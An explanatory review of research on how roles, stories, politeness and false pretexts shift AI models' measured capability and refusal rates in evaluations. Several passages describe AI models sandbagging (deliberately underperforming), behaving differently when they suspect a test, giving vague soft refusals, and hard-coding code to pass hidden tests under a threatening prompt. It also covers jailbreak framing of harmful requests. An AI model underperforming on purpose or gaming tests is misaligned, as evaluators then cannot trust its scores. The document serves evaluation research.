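# How role-play, fiction and false pretexts change the measured capabilities of AI models

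## What a capability score measures and how framing can change it

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. The count depends partly on the wording around each task, such as who the model is supposed to be, who is asking and what the answer is for. This matters most in safety testing, where developers and governments may treat a low score as evidence that a model could not give serious help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

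An evaluator can ask a language model to find the security flaw in a forty-line program and write an input that triggers it. The plain version of this task contains only the program and the instruction. A second version adds a role ("You are a veteran security engineer"). A third puts the program in a heist novel, where a character must break into a vault's control system and the model has to write the scene with a working input in it. A fourth makes a false claim about the purpose, such as that the program is running on a hospital's servers and a repair team is waiting for the result. The program and the correct answer are the same in all four versions. If the model solves 24 of 100 such tasks with the plain wording and 45 with the story, with no retraining in between, at least one of the two scores is a poor measure of what the model can do.

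### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A frame is the text around a fixed task that describes who the model is, who is asking, why, or in what setting. A role prompt is a frame that assigns the model a character or occupation. A false pretext is a frame that states something untrue about the purpose, the requester or the situation. The hospital story above is a false pretext, but the heist novel is not, because nobody presents it as true.

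Capability means what a model can do under some realistic way of asking or using it, whether or not it does so when asked plainly. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define it more exactly. They say a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. For a language model, the background conditions include the prompt (the text the model receives), the provider's filters and the procedure for picking each next word. A frame is therefore also one of these conditions.

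A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks, flattering the user or declining certain requests. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use different formulas for capabilities and propensities. More capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, so they model that chance with a standard formula from educational testing, σ(k(θ − b)). Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task, so they multiply two such curves, σ(k(θ − b₁)) × σ(k(b₂ − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the tendency. They scale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits b₁ and b₂.

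Their example is a system that must choose the pot with more money but is biased towards one colour. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the system fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger preference. The system may be able to compare the two sums in both cases. Evaluators can also shift such tendencies on purpose with system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) bases its procedure on this. A frame can therefore change a score without changing the system's capability.

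Elicitation means getting a model to show its capability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists typical methods: prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line, and generating several candidate answers and choosing the best. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do on a set of tasks and what a given test shows it doing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, checks whether this gap appears in the published literature, where slow publication and limited access to models may add to it.

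### Why underestimation is the costly error

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm such as cyberattacks or weapons development. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a second kind of test, which measures a model's propensity to use such abilities harmfully. The paper also offers a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. Under that rule, a refusal does not count as evidence of safety, because the rule concerns what the model could do if it did not refuse.

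A score that is too low is then more dangerous than one that is too high, which leads to unnecessary precautions. The low score can lead a developer to release a model, or to guard it lightly, because of a weakness that only the test conditions produced. After release, far more people will look for better ways to prompt the model than ever worked on the evaluation. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, says in its elicitation guidelines that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve, even where nobody can retrain the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, which the result of asking the model once does not provide.

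Past underestimates have been large. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects several from cybersecurity. The original success rates on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2 were 5% on buffer overflows (attacks that write past the end of a block of memory) and 24% on more advanced memory corruption. Researchers at Project Zero, a security team at Google, then raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. On another benchmark, InterCode-CTF, five weeks of elicitation raised the success rate from 40% to 92%. These gains show how far a published score can fall below what a better set-up obtains, but none came from a role or a story, so they are not evidence that framing matters. UK AISI estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as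 multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match the elicitation potential misusers could achieve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

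### The score as attempts times successes

Write a for the share of tasks that a model attempts and s for the share of those attempts that succeed. The score is the product of the two. If the model in the opening example attempts 40% of the tasks and solves 60% of the ones it attempts, then

0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

A model that attempts everything and gets 24% right has the same score, but the two models are very different from a safety point of view. A change of wording might more than double the first model's score by getting it to attempt the remaining tasks, whereas the second has none left to attempt. Knowing both factors also lets an evaluator put bounds on how much capability the score may miss because of unattempted tasks.

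Some benchmarks of factual knowledge already measure the factors separately. The grader in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) marks every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of that benchmark, uses both the share correct overall, which is a × s, and the share correct among attempted questions, which is s. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly separate refusal from answer quality when they score jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Their score is (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2, where the last two terms rate the answer's content from 0 to 1. They found that jailbreaks which got past refusals tended to make the answers worse, so a can go up while s goes down.

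*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of one benchmark, found that the benchmark's software computes coverage, the share of outputs from which it could extract an answer, but then discards it. Readers who see only the published accuracy therefore can't tell whether a model answered incorrectly or gave no answer the software could extract.

A story can lower s, the success rate on attempted tasks, without making the model less competent, because it can lead the model to attempt harder tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model attempts 40 and solves 24 under the plain wording, and attempts 90 and solves 45 under the story. The score rises from 0.24 to 0.45, but s falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The model could have solved the same 24 of the original 40 tasks, plus 21 of the 50 that it had previously declined and that happened to be harder. A fair comparison of s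 uses only the tasks that the model attempts under both wordings.

Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that are not directed at the task and judging success on the rest, which is close to measuring s alone. They caution that the verdict becomes unreliable when few outputs remain. With 100 tasks and an attempt rate of 2%, s is calculated from only two answers.

It is also not always clear whether a model has attempted a task. METR lists several behaviours that resemble refusal without an explicit "no". A model may claim that it cannot use the internet when it can, do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it, or describe what completing the task would involve. Evaluators have to decide how to count these behaviours before comparing frames, because a story that turns refusals into vague descriptions would otherwise look like a success.

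### Six routes from frame to score

The simplest route is willingness. The model declines the plain request and accepts the framed one, with no change in what it knows. METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning failures that can make a large difference to a score, do not reflect underlying capability, and would probably disappear after a little further training. (METR describes its categories as informed guesses, which it had not tested experimentally.)

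A provider's filter can produce the same pattern from outside the model. Many companies run separate software that screens what users send and what the model returns, and a frame may avoid the words that trigger it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when the request came in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Either a filter that could read only ordinary text or a gap in the model's refusal training would explain that result.

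Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot because the model may still answer. A deliberately wrong answer counts as an attempt, so it lowers s and looks like lack of skill. A frame could prevent sandbagging by making the test look like ordinary use, or cause it by making ordinary use look like a test. Experiments on sandbagging have mostly used models that researchers built to hide an ability, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that prompting and further training easily recover the hidden ability from earlier models of this kind.

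Framing can also change a score by a fourth route, the imitation of a character's competence, because language models learn from text by people of every level of skill. A prompt that names a veteran engineer may lead the model to write as experts do, and one that names a schoolchild may lead it to make a schoolchild's mistakes. Redwood Research lists human imitation among the reasons a model might underperform. A model that answers as a person would may miss a better method that no person would use, so even an expert role could hold a strong model back.

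A frame can also give the model information about the answer. For example, "You are an expert in memory errors" is a hint about where to look for the flaw. Harding and Sharadin give an extreme case, in which a prompt instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. They check by changing 23 to 24, which should change the output if the model is adding, and by replacing "+" with "plus", which should not. The same check works for the subtler hints in real frames.

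Finally, format and grading can distort a score. An automatic grader may miss a correct answer placed in a story's dialogue, or a lenient grader may give too much credit to confident prose produced by a role. Harding and Sharadin cite an apparent decline in the coding ability of OpenAI's GPT-4 between updates, which came from a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording, an unlucky generation or a parsing fault could each explain it.

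The different ways that framing can change a score leave different evidence. In the table, a helpful-only model is one that its developer trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

| Route | Factor that moves | What the route predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | a | A gain on tasks the model refuses when asked plainly and none on harmless tasks of equal difficulty; little or no gain in a helpful-only model |
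| Provider's filter | a | A gain that depends on surface wording and vanishes when the evaluator reaches the model without the filter |
| Deliberate underperformance | mostly s | A gain when the task looks like real use, largest where a high score would have consequences for the model; further training recovers the same ability |
| Imitation of competence | s | Expert roles help and novice roles hurt, on harmless tasks too; a chemist's role does more for chemistry than for law |
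| Extra information | s | The same facts in a plain prompt give the same gain |
| Format or grading | either | The difference disappears when a careful person re-marks the answers |

Several routes can operate at once. The veteran engineer in the opening example might make the request look legitimate, evoke expert writing and hint at the kind of flaw. Comparing one plain prompt with one framed prompt will rarely separate these effects. Separating them takes further conditions, such as a novice role or a plain prompt with the hint added.

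### Three claims about a frame that works

When someone reports that a frame "unlocked" a model, the report can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

A higher score under a frame can mean that the frame increases compliance (a). The increase is then evidence about the model's safeguards, but it may add nothing new about capability, particularly for a developer who has already tested a helpful-only version.

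Or it can mean that the frame raises accuracy, so that s goes up on tasks the model attempts under either wording. Even then, the model may have been able to solve those tasks with a plain prompt if given more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes the chance p of a right answer in one attempt from the chance of at least one right answer in k independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a plain prompt gets a certain problem right 5% of the time and a role prompt gets it right 40% of the time. Fifty independent attempts with the plain prompt would still have a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer. Whether making fifty attempts is a realistic way to use the model depends on whether the user can recognise the right answer among them. Someone attacking a computer can often try each answer, while someone following a recipe for a toxin mostly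 cannot.

The strongest claim is that the frame reveals ability that no honest prompt reaches. An honest prompt states nothing false about the purpose, the requester or the situation. Role prompts and open fiction can be honest in this sense, so only a false pretext could support the claim. It would have to be compared with honest prompts combined with tools, worked examples and repeated attempts, not just with one bare question. Even then, no experiment can prove the claim, because there are always honest prompts that nobody has tried. Researchers can report at most that a good search failed to find one that worked. This hardly matters for judging risk, because real attackers lie, so an ability that appears only under a lie is still a capability. The claim matters for deciding whether evaluators have to lie as well.

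## Experiments with roles, characters and stakes on questions models will answer

Models attempt nearly every question on harmless topics such as elastic collisions or compound interest, so the attempt rate a stays close to 1. When a new frame changes the score, the change comes from s, the success rate on attempted tasks. Researchers can therefore use exam questions with known answers to test whether a role or an emotional appeal changes the ability a model shows. Most of these experiments use role prompts, which researchers often call personas.

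### The imitation argument

The argument for role prompts is that a model may imitate the competence of the writer its prompt implies. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a text, and good prediction depends partly on judging how competent the writer is. If the first three lines of a proof are muddled, the fourth probably is too, so a model that predicts well may write a muddled line even if it could have finished the proof correctly. A question with no assigned role gives few clues about who is answering, so the model may answer as a typical person would. If so, plain prompts understate the model's ability, and an expert role brings its measured performance closer to that ability.

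OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, reported that the model wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, as if it were matching the quality of the code so far. But a model that responds strongly to buggy code, which is a sample of the writer's work, might hardly respond to a role prompt, which only states who the writer is.

Role prompts became popular soon after the release of ChatGPT. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, mention a well-known Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended "Act as a" followed by a role. Kong and colleagues (2024) then reported, in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, that role prompts improved accuracy on reasoning problems. Some of their roles had no expertise for a model to imitate. For a puzzle about coin flips, for example, the model played the coin. Kong and colleagues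 suggested that role-play worked by getting the model to reason step by step, which would explain why playing a coin could help.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported large gains in arithmetic from prompts that led models to write out their working, without retraining them or assigning them a role. On many tasks where larger models had done no better than smaller ones under standard prompting, scores rose steeply with size with these prompts. The paper concludes that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A better score under a role prompt is weak evidence of imitation by itself, because the role may simply have led the model to write out more of its working.

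Better tests of imitation use novice roles, or compare experts from different fields on the same questions.

### Expert roles on exam questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles and found that none improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin over the question alone. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the person the model was addressing ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The questions were 2,410 items from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. The models came from four open-weight families (models that anyone can download and run). Roles from the question's own field did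 slightly better than other roles.

Using the best role for each question could have raised accuracy significantly. But Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of predicting that role, including classifiers trained for the purpose, and these often did no better than picking at random. Luck could explain much of this pattern, because at least one of 162 attempts at a four-option question will usually be right.

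Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more varied tasks and better controls. They had reviewed 21 earlier papers that used roles to improve performance, and 15 had tested only OpenAI's models, often without naming the version. Some papers had not tested the models without a role, so they could not show that the role helped. In their own experiment, the researchers tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and logic.

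Expert roles mostly made no significant difference or helped slightly. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, they significantly lowered the score on 0% to 22% of tasks. The best result was for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, where one kind of expert role improved the score on 37% of tasks and lowered it on none. But very specialised roles made Google's Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

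The roles that helped most also contained the most information about the question. Some roles were fixed for a whole subject, such as "You are an expert in physics". Another model wrote the rest after reading each question, at three levels of detail. For one physics problem, the levels were expertise in physics, in classical mechanics and in elastic collisions. Only the two narrower levels produced a significant average gain. But a prompt that mentions elastic collisions also indicates which part of physics to use. In another task, the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted real-world facts. One sample role for that task described an expert in applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is also an instruction about how to answer. The experiment did not include a plain prompt with the same hint and no role, which would have shown how much the expertise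 itself contributes.

The relevance of the expertise made little difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ranked the experts as unrelated to the task, related to it or exactly matched, and each step closer added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy on average. A chemist's role would therefore raise accuracy on chemistry questions by about 0.4 points more than a lawyer's. Each step in specialisation added 0.8 points, and each of the five steps in education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, added 0.7, or about 3.5 points in total. These differences are in the direction expected from the imitation argument, and with so many questions they were statistically significant. But they are far too small to suggest that models can do much more than they show with plain prompts.

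*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 roles on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B, a small model, had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when given a mathematician's role it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, although there is only one.

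Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. That fits the larger drop from the longer role, but any long, irrelevant preamble might have the same effect. Their models and role descriptions differed from those in *Principled Personas*, which may be why they found a loss and *Principled Personas* mostly found no change. Neither found a large average gain in accuracy.

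Many users believe that expert roles help, perhaps partly because the responses look more expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,140 open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. A simple expert role raised the grade for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The accuracy grade was 4.05 with and without the role. Roles chosen to fit each question made the answers deeper still, but also longer and less clear.

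Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model grades out of 10. Expert roles raised the grade by 0.60 for science and engineering questions and by 0.65 for extracting information from text, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. They attribute the gain in science to a more structured layout, which the grading model scored higher, and say the role added no factual knowledge. A team that uses a model as judge could therefore mistake a change in presentation for a change in ability.

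### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the largest effects when they gave models irrelevant details. They told models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green" before asking the same questions, using 12 names and six colours. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points.

That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because it compares the lowest score in each group of names or colours with the score without a role. Even if names had no effect, the lowest of 12 slightly noisy scores would tend to fall below the baseline. A separate analysis that averaged over all names and colours still found a significant drop, so chance does not fully explain the effect. Larger models were no less sensitive. An added instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

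Imitation cannot easily explain these drops, since people who like green are not known to be bad at algebra. The models seem to be reacting to prompt changes that carry no information about competence. Measuring the gain from an expert role against a prompt with no role therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of adding any sentence. An irrelevant role of the same length is a better control, but few of the early experiments had one.

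### Roles below the model's level

Novice roles test the imitation argument by showing whether a role can also lower a model's performance. Most models can answer primary-school questions with or without help, but a model that matched its character's competence would fail at calculus when playing a small child.

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,568 multiple-choice questions from real school examinations, with 392 at each of four levels from elementary school to A-level, the British examination for school leavers. They gave six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, to three small open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think.

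Naming a role barely changed accuracy. Gemma answered 89.0% of the questions correctly without a role and 88.4% on average across the six roles. Qwen went from 91.6% to 91.5% and OLMo from 85.9% to 85.3%. The models were nearly as accurate in the role of a kindergartener as in the role of a university teacher. Accuracy also varied little by role in two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The models changed their style somewhat, so a response could sound like a child's and still contain correct algebra.

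More detailed prompts lowered two of the three models' accuracy on questions above the role's level. The table gives each model's accuracy on these questions, averaged over the roles.

| What the prompt contained, besides the role | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.811 |
| A description of what the character knows and how it talks | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.808 |
| A sample of the character's reasoning, with an order to guess at random on hard questions | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
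| An order to stop when a question is beyond the character | 0.519 | 0.651 | 0.805 |
| An order to answer "idk" (I don't know) when a question is beyond the character | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.802 |

The description is the best test of imitation. The kindergartener's description says the character does not know fractions, algebra or formal science, but it does not tell the model to give up. With the description alone, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. It fell sharply only when the prompt also told the model to guess, stop or write "idk".

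Those orders affect whether the model attempts the question. The researchers marked a response as wrong if it didn't clearly choose one of the four options, so an "idk" counted as an error. If Gemma had written "idk" on 56% of the above-level questions and answered the rest with its usual accuracy of 0.844, it would have scored 0.44 × 0.844, or about 0.37, which matches the measured score. The drop may therefore come entirely from a, the attempt rate, with no change in how well the model does when it tries. When the frame itself tells the model to abstain, even questions it would otherwise answer are no longer a clean test of s.

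OLMo did not follow even the explicit orders, and its written reasoning rarely mentioned the role. Sarapat and colleagues got it to comply by writing the opening of its response, including a reminder of the character's limits. Its accuracy on questions above the character's level then fell to 0.249, about what random guessing would give. But its accuracy on questions the character should be able to answer also fell, from 0.881 to 0.511. The intervention suppressed the model's ability in general, so it poorly imitated a student who knows some things and not others.

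Being told to play a beginner lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 much more than that of Qwen3.5-4B, a less capable model, in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 answered 96.8% of 250 multiple-choice questions correctly under the normal prompt. When the prompt told it to answer as a beginner who often gets things wrong, and to include the beginner's mistakes, its accuracy fell to 32.0%. The same prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy only from 90.2% to 83.5%. GPT-5.6 still gave a complete answer each time and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four options, so their format would not reveal the cause of the drop.

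This prompt asks for mistakes, so the result is closer to obedience than to the unprompted imitation that the argument describes. The imitation also isn't very faithful, since a real model with 0.6 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.51 on the full question set, well above GPT-5.6 in its beginner role. Some other requests for weakness didn't lower GPT-5.6's accuracy, which stayed at 0.976 when Gan and colleagues told it to imitate a small language model, to answer only 40% of questions correctly, or to give its first instinct.

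Beginner roles are a bigger concern for measuring capability than expert roles, because an expert role adds little while a beginner role can hide nearly everything a strong model knows. A test that uses role-playing models in place of unskilled people could err in either direction. Only telling the model to play a novice leaves it far too competent, while asking it to make mistakes can make it far too weak.

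### Politeness, praise and threats

Some frames change the tone or the stakes but not the model's identity. A user might say please, express frustration or warn that a project will be cancelled if the answer is wrong. The imitation argument could apply to these frames too, because people may write more careful answers to polite or urgent questions. But the measured effects on accuracy are small, and the experiments vary widely in quality.

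The best-controlled comparison concerns politeness. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, each asked 100 times beginning with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer the following question". They then counted the questions that each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90 or in a majority. Only one of the six comparisons, covering two models at three thresholds, was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini answered 6.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly in a majority of runs when the prompt said please. GPT-4o did 4 points better when given the order, but this could have been chance.

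On one question, however, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These are the extremes among 198 questions, but with 100 runs per wording, differences of that size are very unlikely to be noise. Meincke and colleagues could not say why the wording mattered so much for particular questions. Such differences average out in a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but they may not in a test with only five or ten long tasks, which is common when each task is expensive to run.

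Removing the instruction to state the answer in a fixed form had a clearer effect than politeness. It lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o mini by 12.1 points. The instruction made the models more consistent, but it did not significantly change the share of questions that either model got right in a majority of runs.

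Emotional appeals barely changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy on factual questions in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to the questions. Encouragement written by people had the largest effect, raising accuracy from 0.91 to 0.93, while anger lowered it by about a tenth of a percent. The researchers ran no significance tests, and accuracy without any emotional text varied between 0.89 and 0.93 from one comparison to the next. That spread is twice as large as the biggest effect, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that encouragement helped.

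*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested threats in a smaller experiment. It gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters, four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. After its first attempt, the model received a follow-up message whose tone varied between runs. One version warned that the project would be cut if the benchmark did not pass. The final code passed all the visible tests in 9 of 20 runs after this threat, compared with 1 of 20 after a calm message.

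The calm and threatening messages asked for different things, which may explain the difference in passing code rather than fear or effort, so the result does not show that a threat unlocks coding skill. The calm message told the model that it could not satisfy the constraint honestly and asked for a truthful answer, so a model that explained the problem and wrote no working code was doing what the message asked. The threatening message also mentioned that nobody was checking the hidden tests in this phase, and a program can pass those tests by ignoring the impossible constraint. The sample is also small. A rate of 45% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points even if all 20 runs were independent, and these runs were five repetitions of each of four tasks.

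Usman found that the model used language about hard-coding or narrow fixes in 11 of 20 runs after a message that explicitly allowed a narrow shortcut, in 2 of 20 after the threat and in none after the calm message. Emotional pressure seems to have mattered less than a plain statement of what would count as success.

### Reasoning models and the strongest models

If roles once helped by getting models to reason in steps, they should help less now that developers train models to do so anyway. The evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Every role raised these models' MT-Bench grades for reasoning, coding and science, but expert roles did no better than randomly chosen ones. In a model without this training, expert roles usually beat random ones, though most expert roles still led to a lower overall grade than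 the plain prompt.

So the reasoning models still showed gains, but these were no longer connected to expertise. Hu and colleagues think any long, structured text at the start sets off the reasoning that the models learned in training. This is plausible and fits Kong and colleagues' result with the coin, but a test with long text that assigns no role would help confirm it. A model graded the open-ended answers, so the grades may partly reflect presentation.

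The school benchmark suggests that roles have smaller effects on reasoning models, since naming a role barely changed accuracy in any of the three it tested. But it wasn't designed to look for gains, and it didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. That comparison would be easy to run, because Gemma and Qwen both have a thinking mode that users can switch off. Until someone runs it with an expert role, an irrelevant role and no role, the claim that reasoning training makes role prompts obsolete will rest on comparisons between different models.

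The evidence that these prompts improve accuracy is even weaker for frontier models, meaning the most capable available at the time. None of the experiments above found that a role, a character or an emotional appeal made a frontier model much more accurate. GPT-5.6 scored 0.976 with three of the instructions, compared with its normal 0.968, but that is a difference of two answers out of 250. It normally got only eight wrong, so even a perfect prompt could have raised its score by just 3.2 percentage points.

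Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) for 150 short stories and 150 pieces of practical advice. None of the 300 responses solved its problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials, so the direct request drew out material that the fictional setting had not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fiction makes models less restrained in general, because the tasks had no right answers, one person classified all the responses, and the story prompts never asked for anything supernatural.

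An expert role could produce a large gain only on tasks that a model usually fails. None of these experiments tested an expert role on such tasks with a leading 2026 model. The small effects on older and smaller models make it unlikely that such a role would reveal much hidden capability. However, playing a beginner lowered GPT-5.6's performance many times more than Qwen3.5-4B's, so strong models may not respond to roles as weak ones do.

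## Experiments with fiction and claimed purposes on tasks models may refuse

Models may decline requests that sound dangerous, so the attempt rate a can fall far below 1. A frame can then raise the score by increasing a. Researchers have presented such requests as hypothetical, claimed to have permission, or given some other reason for asking. Most counted how often models complied but did not check whether the answers worked, so their results are evidence about a and only rarely about s, the success rate on attempted tasks.

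### How a refusal becomes a wrong answer

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and service errors as incorrect. This makes sense for an exam, because every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can improve its score by skipping the hard ones. But under this rule, a model that knows an answer and declines to give it scores the same as a model that doesn't know.

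Counting refusals as errors moved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from first place to last among the four models compared in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the others refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. It answered 36 questions incorrectly, so its accuracy was 96.6% on the 1,051 questions it attempted and 79.7% when refusals counted as errors.

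Leaving out refusals can inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because all three of the other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed. If a new frame stopped the refusals and Fable 5 did as well on those questions as on the rest, its score on all the questions would rise by 17 percentage points without any change in its medical knowledge.

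Vague answers are harder to detect than outright refusals. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a possible example from tests of four open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11 challenges, more than any of the other three models, but none of the hard ones. In several responses, it gave high-level advice about how to solve a challenge but ran no commands. Meta says these responses might be "soft refusals" and may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hard challenges.

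The score of zero is weak evidence of hidden ability. Each of the other models solved only one of the eight hard challenges, so the difference is a single task, and a model that can't solve a challenge may also give general advice instead. An ordinary refusal count would not show whether the model has hidden ability either. Meta's published refusal rates cover only tests without tools, where gpt-oss-120b never refused more than 3.75% of questions.

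Developers also train some models to avoid flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method, which rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, for example by answering part of a request or suggesting a safer alternative. Among safe responses to malicious requests, the method raised helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is probably better for users, but it makes benchmark results harder to interpret. If a model answers a hacking task with safe general advice, an automatic grader will usually record a failed attempt. The model's unwillingness then lowers s instead of a, and a frame that gets it to run the commands will seem to have made it more skilled.

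### Real and hypothetical versions of the same request

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presented 2,587 tasks to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight model with eight billion parameters, once as real and once as hypothetical. The model's rate of outright refusal fell from 16.5% when the tasks were presented as real to 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical.

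Clear compliance hardly changed, rising from 11.2% to 11.4%. Ambiguous responses rose from 72.1% to 77.6%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals. The model may have replaced a plain "no" with a vague answer, in which case the hypothetical frame produced almost no extra help. Alternatively, the ambiguous responses may have contained help that the classifier missed. Nayan and colleagues say that their estimates of behaviour rely mainly on a simple heuristic, which classified about three-quarters of the responses as neither refusal nor compliance.

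The frame did have some effect. The model's written reasoning contained signs that it was treating the task as hypothetical in 23.3% of cases, up from 12.0%. Switches from refusal to compliance were also about twice as common as switches the other way. Total compliance stayed flat because other responses moved from compliance to ambiguity.

A second experiment tested 35 open-weight models on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers compared the original wording with four frames: an academic style, a statement that the situation was real, a statement that a grader would assess the response, and a frame they called "structured deception". Another AI model judged whether each response complied. The table compares its judgments with the results of a simpler keyword search.

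| Frame | Mean compliance, AI judge | Mean compliance, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic style | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| "Structured deception" | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| Told that the situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |
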